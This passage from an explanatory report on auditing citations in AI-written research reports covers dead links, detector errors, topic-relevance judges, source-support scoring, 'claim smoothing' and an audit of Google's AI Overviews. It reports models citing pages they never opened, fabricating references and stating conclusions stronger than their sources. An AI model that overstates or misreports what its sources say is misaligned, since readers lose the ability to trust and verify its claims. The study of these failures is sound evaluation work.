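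The chat histories provide more direct evidence. Amani and colleagues found "hallucinated" URLs even among citations that the models had selected from search results. A model can't have invented an address that a search engine gave it. Some of these URLs probably belonged to real pages that had gone offline without being archived, although a search engine may also return a faulty address.

Other errors could make the published rates too low. Rao and colleagues didn't count 403 responses as failures, and some of the blocked addresses may be fabricated. But their main rule counts timeouts and failed connections, which could make the rates too high, since about half of the links with failed connections in the browser check weren't dead. Because the errors go in both directions and their size hasn't been measured, the 3% to 13% is better treated as an estimate than as a lower bound.

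### When the detector is at fault

An automated check can go badly wrong, as İlter's study of survey papers shows. The first version, from January 2026, reported that 17.0% of citations in 50 papers led to no identifiable work and called them "phantoms". The second version, from November, withdrew that result. İlter reread the bibliographies from the papers' source files and found 13 fabricated references among the 9,012 that could be checked, or 0.14%.

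The original program extracted references from PDF files, where spaces between words often disappear. When a paper's identifier ran into the text that followed it, the program looked up the whole string, found nothing and recorded a fabrication. It also extracted fragments of tables and captions as references. Of the 939 supposed fabrications, 731 matched a reference in the source files, and none of those was fabricated. The other 208 matched no reference in those files.

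The program also missed the actual fabrications. It had extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers, and 9 of the 13 fabricated references were in those papers. Most of the 13 combined parts of real publications. One had invented authors and an altered title but would have passed an identifier check, because its identifier was the correct one for a paper on Self-Refine, a method for improving a model's answers.

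These references came from survey papers, so the 0.14% isn't an estimate for AI-generated reports, but the same kind of detector error can affect any audit. A similar error occurred in Jeong's work on medical citations, where rate-limit errors were miscounted as fabrications. Rao and colleagues used pattern matching to extract links from the ten systems' answers, which could leave a stray character at the end of an address and produce a 404 with no archived copy. Checking the GPT models' roughly 110 dead links by hand would show whether this explains why none of them was stale.

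İlter's revised method records a reference as "not found" only if every search finished without a match. If a search failed or the entry had too little text, it records "not checked", so a failed lookup never counts as evidence that a work doesn't exist. İlter also reviewed the doubtful cases by hand with help from an AI assistant. This was essential because most references that the program couldn't confirm turned out to be real.

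### Letting a model check its own links

Rao and colleagues also tested whether models could repair their links before answering. They gave urlhealth to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and asked each model 435 questions from ExpertQA. The models could check an address, replace it if it failed, and check again. Claude typically took four rounds and the other two models took two.

The non-resolving rate fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude, which are 26-fold, 79-fold and 6-fold reductions. GPT-5.1 does worse in the same paper's more detailed breakdown, where 0.6% of its links were dead and another 1.8% were probably fabricated. Between 10% and 20% of each model's links remained "unknown", so the low failure rates don't mean that nearly all the links worked. Gemini had the highest share of confirmed live links, at 88.9%.

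The size of the improvement is also uncertain. If the earlier rates came from the lists of search results that Rao and colleagues used in their main study, part of the fall may reflect the difference between all the pages a search returned and the few a model cited. The same tool guided the corrections and measured the result, so a soft 404 would count as live at both stages.

A model must also be able to act on the tool's results. In an earlier trial, the smaller GPT-5 nano called urlhealth but kept proposing addresses that the tool had already rejected, for up to 14 rounds. Of its final links, 7.5% were still not live.

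Rao and colleagues measured whether the replacement links worked, but didn't check whether the new pages contained the claims. Suppose a model learns that its link to the Kellmouth traffic survey is dead and replaces it with a link to a page about the bridge's history. The model's link score goes up, but a reader still can't use the link to verify the traffic count.

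## Checking whether the page is on the same topic

Checking whether a cited page is on the same subject as the claim catches some serious errors with little effort, but a page can pass this check and still contain none of the claim's content.

### How a judge decides

Onweller and colleagues give a language model the claim, without its citation marks, and the first 5,000 characters of the cited page. The model answers whether the page addresses the same topic as the claim, yes (1) or no (0), and explains its answer. For the claim that about 12,000 vehicles a day crossed the Kellmouth Bridge in 2019, a page about the bridge's history should score 1 and a page listing the library's opening hours should score 0. The explanation helps people review the scores. If it mentions a bot check or an error message, the claim and page should count as an unverifiable pair.

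The judge receives neither the user's question nor the sentences around the claim. If the parser passes on a sentence such as "It replaced a ferry", a page about any ferry might seem to match. *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments* (2026) reports that models judge search results better when the prompt describes what the searcher wants in more detail. Giving the judge the paragraph around the claim would probably help too.

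A claim also belongs to several topics at once. The traffic claim is about vehicles on one bridge, the county's roads, and transport in general. A judge that defines "topic" narrowly may reject the page on the bridge's history, while one that defines it broadly may accept a page of national road statistics. Two studies could give the same report different relevance scores for this reason alone.

### Similarity scores and graded scales

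An embedding model offers a cheaper comparison. It turns each text into a list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with similar content get similar vectors. A program then calculates the cosine similarity of the two vectors *u* and *v*:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) ÷ (|*u*| × |*v*|)

A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and lower values mean the texts have less in common. The evaluator has to choose a cut-off and gets no explanation for the score.

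Similarity is only a rough measure, even of topic. In *Topic Is Not Agenda*, Yoo (2026) used the citations among 3.58 million scientific papers to divide them into sub-fields and then into smaller groups that share a research agenda. About eight in ten of the papers that embedding models retrieved for a query were outside its agenda.

This kind of score is even worse as a substitute for reading the source. *The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) tested whether such scores could separate answers that followed their source documents from answers that didn't. Sinha set the cut-off to catch about 95% of the bad answers. The score wrongly flagged none of the good answers when the bad ones were swapped in from other questions, but it wrongly flagged every good answer when the bad ones were errors that ChatGPT had made. This is because ChatGPT's errors scored almost the same as the good answers. On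 a scale where higher means further from the source, they averaged 0.33 and the good answers they were compared with averaged 0.30, while swapped answers averaged 0.49 and good ones 0.11.

A swapped answer is like a link to the wrong paper, while ChatGPT's errors are more like a wrong traffic count cited to a page about the right bridge. A language model judge wrongly flagged only 7% of the good answers in the ChatGPT set, but it missed a third of the errors. The answers came from old models, but newer models are unlikely to make errors that are further off topic.

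Some studies use a graded scale instead of a yes or no. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) compares claims in AI-written research proposals with claims in existing papers, to see whether the proposals are new. A judge gives each pair a level ℓ from 1 to 5:

1. the two claims have nothing to do with each other
2. they have a topic in common and nothing more
3. the existing claim covers part of the new one, but they disagree on details that matter
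4. it covers nearly all of the new claim and lacks only small details
5. it covers everything of substance in the new claim

The score is (ℓ − 1) ÷ 4, so a shared topic alone earns 0.25. The scale usefully distinguishes a shared topic from partial coverage, but averaging the scores can hide the difference. Four citations that share only a topic with their claims average 0.25, and so do one perfect citation and three unrelated ones. The engineer's obituary also doesn't fit on a single scale, because it gives the traffic figure in full but is about something else.

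### Why a shared topic is weak evidence

Researchers who study search engines have argued for decades about what relevance means. Saracevic (2007), in a review of that work, describes it as a relation between two things along some property, such as topic or usefulness. Calling a page "relevant" is therefore unclear unless the property is specified. Librarians call topical relevance "aboutness". Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Relevance*, trace the contrast between topical relevance and usefulness to a 1971 paper by William Cooper, who distinguished whether information pertains to the subject of a query from whether it is useful to the person asking.

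Search research has mostly measured whether a document is on topic instead of whether it is useful, because people can label topic more easily. Usefulness depends on what the searcher is trying to do and already knows, which a search engine can only guess. *Leveraging LLMs to Evaluate Usefulness of Document* (2025) therefore gives an LLM judge information about the user's behaviour and the search session, as well as the query and the document.

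Usefulness is easier to judge for a citation than for a search result. The reader who clicks a citation wants to confirm a particular claim, and that claim is written in the report, so a judge can look for it in the source. Evaluators therefore have less reason than search researchers to accept topic as a substitute for usefulness, although topic takes less work to judge.

Changing "12,000 vehicles a day" to "4,000" or "no vehicles at all" doesn't change the claim's topic. A judge that applies the relevance test correctly must therefore give all three versions the same verdict for any given page, although no page could support all of them. The test can't detect a wrong number, a wrong date or a reversed finding, which are among the errors a reader would click the link to rule out.

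Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2026), in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, provide some evidence that a matching topic is a poor guide to whether a source supports a claim. They collected 11,943 claims for which Gemini 2.5 Pro had cited a YouTube video, and had three language models judge whether each video supported its claim. The judges found 3.7% to 18.7% of claims unsupported, depending on the judge and the subject area. Similarity between the claim and the video's title, a rough measure of shared topic, was only weakly and inconsistently related to support. Similarity between the claim and the best-matching passage of the transcript was more strongly related to support than any other feature they tested. This is a correlation from one system that cites videos, but it fits the argument above, since a title gives the topic and only the transcript can contain the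 claim.

### What the check catches

The relevance test is good at finding citations that lead to entirely the wrong page. It would catch the PubMed number that was cited for a vaccine claim but led to an ophthalmology study, an error that a link test misses. It would also catch many links that redirect to a home page or an unused domain. *ScholarEval* (2025) introduces a system for evaluating research ideas against the literature. It counts a reference as invalid only if the link returns a 404, a 410 or a server error, and calls the resulting rate a lower bound. A relevance test could find some of the bad links that this rule misses.

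In Jeong's audit of medical citations, the share of real identifiers that led to a "wrong paper" varied greatly between models, from 13.1% for DeepSeek-V4 and 20.2% for Qwen3.6 to 56.7% for GLM-5.1, although the last figure is based on only 97 citations. A relevance test would probably flag fewer citations, because Jeong applies the label to any real paper that does not support the claim, and some of those papers may be on the right subject.

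Misnumbered references are harder to catch. If an agent drops one entry from its source list, every later number in the report points to the next source along, but all the links still work. A relevance test will catch many of these mismatches in a report that covers bridges, libraries and school meals. But in a report entirely about the Kellmouth Bridge, nearly every source is on the right topic for nearly every claim, so the report could keep a high relevance score even with most of its citations wrong.

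An evaluator can measure this weakness by randomly shuffling a report's citations and running the test again. If 80% of the shuffled pairs pass, a score of 90% for the original report is only 10 percentage points better than chance.

### How the verdict misleads

Broad overview pages pass a relevance check too easily. An encyclopedia article on vaccines matches the topic of almost any claim about vaccines, including claims about trials it never mentions. An agent that cited only this article throughout a vaccine report could get a relevance score close to 100%, even though readers who followed the links could confirm few of the report's claims.

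The judge reads only the first 5,000 characters of a page, or about 800 words, so long pages can fail unfairly. Onweller and colleagues' own paper runs to about 37,700 characters. The judge would stop reading in its introduction, but the abstract would already have made the topic clear. A county's annual report, however, may begin with 800 words of foreword and contents, with the chapter on bridge traffic 60 pages later. Onweller and colleagues mention this limit only for the relevance test, so a citation could fail on relevance and still pass on source support.

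Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello avoid the problem by dividing each transcript into overlapping 300-word passages and keeping the score of the best match. The same could be done with web pages, though it would take more computation if a language model judged every passage. The test would then measure whether any part of the page is about the claim's topic, rather than what the whole page is about. This is an improvement for finding bad citations, since the test would pass the engineer's obituary, which a test of the whole page's topic rejects.

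If the judge receives only the opening of each page, a person should review any pair that fails on relevance but passes on support before counting it as an error.

### One name for different tests

Some studies test relevance, or something close to it, under a name that suggests a stricter test. The most confusing of these names is "citation precision". Zhu and colleagues use the term for part of the reward that trains their agent, with a prompt adapted from an earlier agent, DR Tulu. The judge gives a source 1 ("relevant") if it supports some key points of the claim, and 0 ("irrelevant") if the claim is almost unrelated to it.

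Take the sentence about car prices that gave two figures and a reason for them, and suppose the source has both figures but not the reason. Its precision is 1. Zhu and colleagues grade support under the name "citation recall", where this source would earn 0.5 for partial support. They combine the two scores with a harmonic mean:

*F*<sub>1</sub> = 2 × 0.5 × 1 ÷ (0.5 + 1) ≈ 0.67

The prompt's two definitions also don't cover every citation. The history of the Kellmouth Bridge supports none of the traffic claim's key points, but it is hardly "almost unrelated" to the claim. The judge has to choose a definition even though neither fits, and citations like this are where a clear rule is most needed.

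*AstaBench* (2025), a set of tests for scientific research agents, uses a judge to check whether quotations from the cited papers support each claim. When only a paper's title is available, the judge is told to count the paper as supporting the claim if the title suggests that it is likely to be relevant. Those verdicts on support are therefore based on a test of relevance, and Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello's result for video titles is a reason to distrust them.

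| Study | What earns a citation full marks for "citation precision" |
|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | The source supports the claim, or supports part of it when the claim's citations support it only together |
| Ning and colleagues | The source fully supports the claim |
| Zhu and colleagues | The source supports some key points of the claim |
| *AstaBench* | The quotation supports the claim or, if there is only a title, the title looks relevant |

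A precision of 80% could thus mean four different things. The term "citation accuracy" can also mislead, because it sounds like a measure of truth. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026), which borrows the measure from DeepResearch Bench, defines it as the percentage of correctly supported citations. The only reliable way to tell what a score measures is to read the judge's instructions.

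### Relevant sources without the claims

The main evidence from human readers comes from Wiki Education, an organisation that trains new Wikipedia editors, many of them university students. It ran all 3,078 articles that its participants had created since 2022 through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text (*Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, 2026). Pangram flagged 178 articles (5.8%), none of them from before the launch of ChatGPT. About half of the organisation's staff then spent a month in the summer of 2025 reviewing the flagged articles.

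The staff expected to find invented sources, but only 7% of the flagged articles, about a dozen, had any. The others cited real and relevant sources. Yet more than two-thirds of the flagged articles failed verification, meaning a reader who opened the cited source would not find the information there. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed. Most of these citations would have passed a link test and a relevance test, and most of the edits looked acceptable to the staff until they opened the sources.

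The audit had no baseline because the staff did not review a sample of the 2,900 articles that Pangram had not flagged, so it's unknown how many of those would also have failed. New editors make citation mistakes without AI too, and reviewers may judge an article more harshly if they know a program has flagged it. The audit therefore can't show how much of the failure was due to AI. It also counts articles, so its two-thirds figure isn't comparable with the share of claim–citation pairs that fail in other studies. The text came from chatbots in use up to mid-2025, which may not have searched the web as a deep research agent does. The audit does establish that, across whole articles, real and relevant sources can accompany claims they don't contain.

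Wiki Education's July 2026 update, *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), reports that the AI detector Pangram now flags just over 10% of what participants in its student programme write, down from a peak in spring 2025. The organisation credits its training and automatic warnings. The rate depends on how often participants paste in AI text and how often Pangram detects it, so the fall is not evidence that chatbots now cite their sources better. Wiki Education says it has no good way to estimate how much AI text the detector misses.

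The organisation treats a flag as a reason to check the citations, not as proof that a chatbot wrote the text. Staff remove flagged text from live articles and ask the editor to confirm every claim by quoting the source paragraph that the claim summarises. The text may go back if the editor can do this. A source that is only on the right topic fails this check because it has no paragraph that makes the claim.

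## Checking whether the source says what the claim says

A source-support test compares a claim with the text of the cited page. The result depends heavily on which verdicts the judge can give and how much of the source the judge reads.

### From claim to verdict

Suppose a report contains the sentence "About 12,000 vehicles a day crossed the Kellmouth Bridge in 2019, more than any other bridge in the county", with a link to the county's traffic survey. A checker, whether a person or a language model, works in four steps.

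1. Isolate the claim. This sentence contains two, a traffic count and a ranking. In *Dr.Credit* (2026), which describes a way of training research agents, the judge first splits each claim into its "material factual propositions".
2. Find the passage. The checker searches the source, including its tables and notes, for the text that bears most directly on the claim. In *InsightRAG* (2026), a study of AI-written scientific surveys, the judge must copy out this passage even when it finds no support, so a person can review the verdict without reading the whole paper.
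3. Compare the details. A passage can contain the figure 12,000 and still not support the claim. It may give 12,000 vehicles a week (a different number), a count from 2009 (a different date), a count for summer weekdays (a narrower scope) or a forecast that traffic "could reach" 12,000 (less certainty).
4. Give a verdict based only on the source. A judge that also used its own knowledge might pass the vaccine claim that cited an ophthalmology paper, because the efficacy figure was roughly right.

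The checker may draw simple inferences. *DEER* counts a claim as supported if the text "explicitly states or clearly implies" it. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, lets a judge combine several passages but not supply a missing premise.

### The Fact Check rule

For their Fact Check score, Onweller and colleagues have a language model compare the facts, numbers, dates and assertions in a claim with the cited page. Each pair of claim and page scores 1 if the page supports the facts or is consistent with them, and 0 if the facts are contradicted, absent or uncertain.

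A score of 0 can therefore mean three things. If the survey gives 4,000 vehicles a day, the report has misstated its source and the sentence needs correcting. If the survey has no traffic count, the sentence may be right and need only a better source. If the judge is uncertain, perhaps because the page loaded badly, someone should check the page again. GPT-5.4 failed on 52.3% of its pairs, but the published score doesn't show how many of those claims contradicted their sources.

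The word "consistent" creates a different problem, because a page can be consistent with a claim without stating it. A page states a claim if a reader could learn the claim from it, but it is consistent with any claim it doesn't rule out. The history of the Kellmouth Bridge gives no traffic count, so it is consistent with 12,000 vehicles a day and also with 4,000. Under the Fact Check rule, this page qualifies for both a 1, because it is consistent with the claim, and a 0, because the fact is absent.

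The sensible reading is that "absent" takes priority and "consistent" covers only paraphrase and rounding, such as writing "about 12,000" for a count of 11,960. Onweller and colleagues don't state this, though they reviewed 50 to 100 of the judge's verdicts by hand, which may have settled such cases. A more lenient judge using the same wording would give higher scores.

### Scales with more than two verdicts

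Many studies let the judge give partial credit. The judge in *Dr.Credit* gives 2 points for full support, 1 for partial support and 0 for none. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses four verdicts: fully supported, partially supported, not supported and contradicted. *CompareDR* has a separate verdict, "insufficient material", and its instructions to the judge include the rule "Failed acquisition is not contradiction."

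The table applies these rules to the claim that the Kellmouth Bridge carried about 12,000 vehicles a day, more than any other bridge in the county.

| Study | Page gives 12,000 and doesn't mention other bridges | Page gives 12,000 and names a busier bridge | Nobody could read the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onweller and colleagues | 0, or 1 if "consistent" is enough | 0 | 0 |
| *InsightRAG* | supported | supported | unsupported |
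| *Dr.Credit* | 1 out of 2 | 1 out of 2 | no rule given |
| Zhang and colleagues | partially supported | contradicted | no rule given |
| *CompareDR* | partial | partial or contradicted | insufficient material |

*InsightRAG* appears lenient here because its judge gives three labels but its published rate counts partial support as support. It also marks sources that could not be retrieved as unsupported. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), a study of how agents revise reports, instead labels weakly supported claims "insufficient". Readers can learn little from a percentage of "supported" claims unless they know how partially supported claims were counted.

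The difference in the middle column is more serious. The page directly contradicts half of the sentence, but the *Dr.Credit* rule gives it the same score as a page that doesn't address that half. Zhang and colleagues give contradiction priority over every other verdict. That seems the better rule for readers, who would want to know about the error even if the rest of the sentence is accurate.

The way a study summarises its verdicts can also change which system looks best. Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, scored each pair 1 for full support, 0 for partial support and −1 for none. They published two results for each system, the average score and the share of pairs with full support. Since the average equals the share with full support minus the share with none, the other two shares follow by subtraction:

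| System | Average score | Full support | Partial support | No support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.55 | 69% | 17% | 14% |
| OpenAI | 0.49 | 71% | 7% | 22% |
| Gemini | 0.46 | 55% | 36% | 9% |
| Perplexity | 0.42 | 56% | 30% | 14% |

Qwen has the best average, OpenAI has the most fully supported pairs, and Gemini has the fewest pairs with no support. The ranking matters less than how easily it changes with the measure, because these are 2025 systems and several of the researchers work for Alibaba, which makes Qwen. Publishing the share of pairs that received each verdict would let readers choose their own standard.

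### How much of the source the judge reads

A judge can check a claim only against the text it receives. The shortest text in common use is a search snippet, the few lines that a search engine shows for each result. If an agent writes a claim from a snippet and the judge reads the same snippet, the test shows only that the agent copied it correctly. Both would miss a condition stated further down the page. *CompareDR* gives its judge passages from the body of the source instead of snippets.

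Abstracts of scientific papers are more informative but leave out much of the detail that reports cite. *Benchmarking Literature Retrieval for a Model Organism* (2026) describes a search for the paper behind a particular finding, among papers about the slime mould *Dictyostelium*. The search system ranked the paper 54th when it could search only abstracts and first when it could search full texts, because the evidence was in the body of the article.

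In *DeepSciVerify*, Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues (2026) gave four models 565 claims, each with the abstract of a cited paper, and asked them to judge whether the abstract supported the claim, contradicted it or gave too little information. GPT-5.4 answered "not enough information" for 33% of the claims that the abstract did support. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the opposite error, accepting 34% of the claims for which the abstract gave too little information.

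Giving a model the full paper doesn't always make its verdicts more accurate. In a test on 91 further claims, the models could use the full paper when they couldn't reach a verdict from the abstract. GPT-5.4's share of correct verdicts rose from 74.4% to 79.1%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 barely improved and GPT-4 did slightly worse. In the best method, GPT-5.4 read the abstract and, if it couldn't reach a verdict, GPT-4 read the two passages of the paper most similar to the claim. This method scored 86.7%, compared with 82.2% for the best judge using abstracts alone.

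That gain amounts to about four claims, so it is weak evidence for this method. The dataset may also understate the value of full texts. Its correct answers describe what the abstract supports, so a judge that found a fact missing from the abstract in the body of the paper could be marked wrong.

Truncating a source's text is riskier when checking whether it supports a claim than when checking its topic, because a particular fact can be anywhere on the page. In *ScholarCatalyst* (2026), a benchmark for finding scientific papers, a limit of 12,000 characters covered about 41% of the body of a typical paper. A limit of 5,000 characters would cover about 17%.

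Onweller and colleagues don't say whether the 5,000-character limit in their relevance test also applied to Fact Check. If it did, some of the claims they scored as failures had support further down the page. Let *q* be the share of pairs in which the full page supports the claim, and *r* the share of those pairs in which the evidence falls within the first 5,000 characters. If the judge made no other errors:

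measured score = *q* × *r*

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8%, the highest of any model. Since *q* can't exceed 1, *r* must have been at least 0.768 for its citations. If *r* was at least that high for GPT-5.4 too, its score of 47.7% would mean a true rate of no more than 47.7% ÷ 0.768, or about 62%. Truncation could therefore explain part of the low scores, but more than a third of GPT-5.4's pairs would still lack support. This assumes that both models cited similar pages. A model that cited longer, more detailed documents would lose more points to truncation.

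### When the source is a single quote

Zhang and colleagues tested the narrowest case, in which the judge reads only a quote that the model has chosen. They gave 14 models 222 clinical questions, which another model had written from four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. Each model received the same relevant sections of the guidelines and had to answer in two or three sentences, with a short, word-for-word quote attached to each claim. A program checked that each quote appeared in the guideline, and a judge decided whether it supported the claim.

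Scores for the same answers depend heavily on whether partial support counts. Among claims with a genuine quote, the share with full support ranged from 33.8% for Kimi K3 to 79.0% for GPT-5 mini. When partial support also counted, 11 of the 14 models scored above 98%.

Claude Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant patient should be advised about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from 12 weeks' gestation to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia. The quote given as support included the dose and the purpose but not when to start. Across all models, about 87% of the cases where a quote didn't fully support its claim were like this one, with part of the claim missing from the quote. Most of the rest overstated how strong a recommendation was or how broad a group it applied to. Of 7,049 claims with a genuine quote, only two contradicted it.

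Zhang and colleagues then had the judge look for the missing evidence in the sections each model had read. The table gives results for six of the models as shares of all their claims, including claims without a genuine quote.

| Model | Has a genuine quote | Quotes fully support the claim | Fully supported after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
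| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Most of the claims by Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 were therefore supported by the guidelines, but the models had quoted too little. The figures in the last column may be somewhat high, because no second judge confirmed that each recovered passage supported the whole claim. A program confirmed only that the passage was genuine.

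Part of the problem was the request for a "short" quote. When Zhang and colleagues asked instead for a passage supporting every point of the claim, full support rose by an average of 11.3 percentage points and the quotes became about 27% longer. Longer claims, which have more details to support, were also fully supported less often. Claude Opus 5's quotes fully supported 59.3% of its claims of under 25 words but 28.1% of those with 35 words or more. GPT-5.4 did better than Claude Opus 5 at every length, so claim length doesn't explain the whole gap between the two models.

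These conditions were favourable, because the researchers knew that the guidelines contained the answers. A deep research agent has to find its own sources.

### Whether a quote helps the person checking

Showing the relevant passage makes checking faster. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked 162 people to judge AI-generated answers about three news articles on conservation research. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third had an explanation written by a language model.

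| Material shown | Time per correct verdict | Correct verdicts | Answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 71.5% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 64.7% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 86.5% |

The differences in overall accuracy could have been due to chance. But people who read the explanations accepted far too many answers and were significantly worse at spotting the wrong ones. This danger may be smaller outside the experiment, since the researchers had told the model to justify each answer. Even so, a checker is better off reading the source's own words than a model's account of them.

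A passage can also be too short to check a claim against. In *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026), people successfully verified 94% of claims when they could reveal evidence one sentence at a time, with the most useful first, but 74% when they were given a fixed selection of sentences, mostly because they more often couldn't decide. Linking a quote to its place in the full text would also let readers see more evidence when they need it.

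Highlighting evidence may also make people less critical. In *HoT* (2025), highlighting the key facts in a question and answer cut checking time from about 62 to 47 seconds but made users more likely to accept the answer. Quotes could have the same effect, particularly since the model that wrote the claim also chooses the quote. For example, it may quote a finding but leave out the next sentence, which limits that finding to one group of patients.

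### Claims that are stronger than their sources

Research reports often draw a conclusion from many sources, and no single quote can show whether such a conclusion is fair. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) calls a claim "smoothed" if some of the evidence supports it but the evidence as a whole justifies only something weaker or narrower. The report may have left out a condition, a hedge or a disagreement between studies.

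One report concluded that a technique "fundamentally resolves" the problem of differences in data between institutions that train an AI model together. The evidence showed that the technique reduces the problem, but that performance still falls as the differences grow. Other reports combined findings that nobody had tested together, for example by concluding that three ways of saving computation would all work at once.

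Singha Roy and colleagues measure smoothing in five steps:

1. A language model extracts the report's main conclusions, with any hedges and conditions.
2. For each conclusion, one agent searches all the documents that the report cites for supporting evidence. A second agent searches them for evidence that limits or contradicts the conclusion.
3. A model identifies the different aspects of the conclusion that the documents address, such as cost or accuracy.
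4. It sorts the evidence by aspect, so that findings on the same point are side by side.
5. A judge scores the conclusion from 1 to 5 according to the smallest revision that would make it faithful. A 1 needs no change, a 2 needs an added caveat, a 3 needs a change to the claim itself, a 4 needs a substantially narrower or mixed conclusion, and a 5 needs a different conclusion.

The second agent makes this test stricter than an ordinary check of source support, because a judge that looks only for the best supporting passage can miss a paragraph that qualifies it.

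The study covered seven systems and four sets of research questions. On the largest set, the share of main conclusions that scored 3 or more was 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 29% for GPT-5.6 Luna, 52% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini's deep research agent. Scores of 5 were rare. A human annotator agreed with only 62% of the judge's scores of 3 or more, so the true rates may be lower.

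One likely cause is that agents cite pages they haven't opened. Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited and otherwise worked almost entirely from search snippets, typically 585 characters long. Claude Sonnet 5 opened only 2%. To test this, Singha Roy and colleagues had both models answer 61 of the questions again. They gave each model the full text of the documents it had cited, told it to match each claim to the strength of its evidence, or did both. The table shows the share of conclusions that scored 3 or more.

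| Condition | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search with instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents with instructions | 12% | 25% |

Each change lowered the rate, and together they cut it by more than half. An agent can't report a condition it was never given, and the result for full documents alone suggests that it often omits conditions even when it has the text. The improved reports were 30% to 40% longer and contained slightly fewer main conclusions. In the examples that Singha Roy and colleagues describe, the central message stayed much the same, but the reports dropped absolute wording and added the limits stated in their sources.

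## Checking whether the claim is true

A "factual accuracy" score based only on the cited page, such as Onweller and colleagues' Fact Check, measures whether the page supports the claim. To find out whether the claim is true, a checker has to look for evidence beyond that page.

### Four combinations of support and truth

Support and truth can combine in four ways.

- Supported and true. Suppose the model that put the efficacy of an mRNA vaccine at about 91% had cited the review that reports 91.3%. A reader could have opened the review and confirmed the figure, losing only the time it took.
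- Unsupported and true. The model actually cited an ophthalmology paper. A reader who trusts the report still gets roughly the right figure, but one who opens the paper can't confirm it and may reject a true claim.
- Supported and false. Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, published a blog post about an invented hot-dog-eating championship that he had supposedly won. A day later Google ranked him first among hot-dog-eating tech journalists and mentioned his victory, according to The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?*. A reader who checks the post finds the claim confirmed and has more reason to believe it.
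- Unsupported and false. Asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google linked to the organisation's website, which lists him, but answered that there was no record of his induction. This misleads anyone who doesn't click, but a reader who opens the page can discover the error.

Some citations don't fit any of these cases. Google also gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but the museum opened in May 1986. One of the three sources, a Wikipedia page, gave both years. A judge that looks for the best supporting passage would accept that page, while one that gives priority to contradictions would reject it.

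Separate totals for support and truth don't show how many claims fall into each combination of the two, such as supported but false. If a share *s* of claims is supported and a share *t* is true, the share that is both lies between max(0, *s* + *t* − 1) and min(*s*, *t*). With *s* = 60% and *t* = 85%, from 0% to 15% of all claims could be supported but false. To narrow this range, an evaluator has to check the same claims for both support and truth.

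### An audit of Google's AI Overviews

For an April 2026 *New York Times* article, the start-up Oumi tested whether Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above the search results, were accurate and supported by their sources. It ran 4,326 searches using SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of factual questions with known answers. The first round was in October 2025, when Google's Gemini 2 model answered the hardest questions, and the second was in February 2026, after an upgrade to Gemini 3. One language model compared each Overview with the known answer, and another, Oumi's own HallOumi++, checked whether the cited sources supported each sentence.

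Accuracy rose from 85% to 91%. But among the correct answers, the share not fully supported by the linked pages rose from 37% to 56%. Multiplying these figures gives the shares of all answers:

| | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and fully supported | 54% | 40% |
| Correct but not fully supported | 31% | 51% |
| Incorrect | 15% | 9% |

Readers therefore received fewer wrong answers but could fully confirm fewer of the right ones. The last row combines two of the four cases, because the published figures don't show how many incorrect answers had support.

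The two measures also cover different text. An Overview is "correct" if it answers the question, but "fully supported" only if the sources support everything in it. An Overview that gave the right year and cited a good source for it would still count among the 56% if it added an unsupported remark about something else.

Google called the study seriously flawed. A spokesperson said SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't reflect what people search for. Wrong answers in the benchmark could make some correct Overviews look wrong, but Oumi replies that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about three percentage points of their scores on a version Google has corrected. The second objection is stronger because, as The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out, SimpleQA includes only questions that at least one AI model failed in an earlier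 screening. The 9% is therefore a poor estimate of the error rate in everyday searches. The Star applied that rate to all Google searches to get its figure of tens of millions of wrong answers an hour, although some searches produce no Overview.

Neither objection explains the fall in support, because both rounds used the same questions. A more important limitation is that Oumi checked claims only against the page fragments that AI Overviews often link to, so it could miss support elsewhere on the page. A change in how Google selects fragments could explain part of the rise from 37% to 56%. Oumi also excluded Overviews with other kinds of links and doesn't say how many Overviews remained.

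The automatic judges make mistakes too. Oumi checked some of HallOumi's verdicts by hand and reports no false positives and about 3% false negatives on 25 accurate Overviews. That sample is too small to establish the error rate. Oumi also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells tools for building models like HallOumi.

### Counting claims or answers

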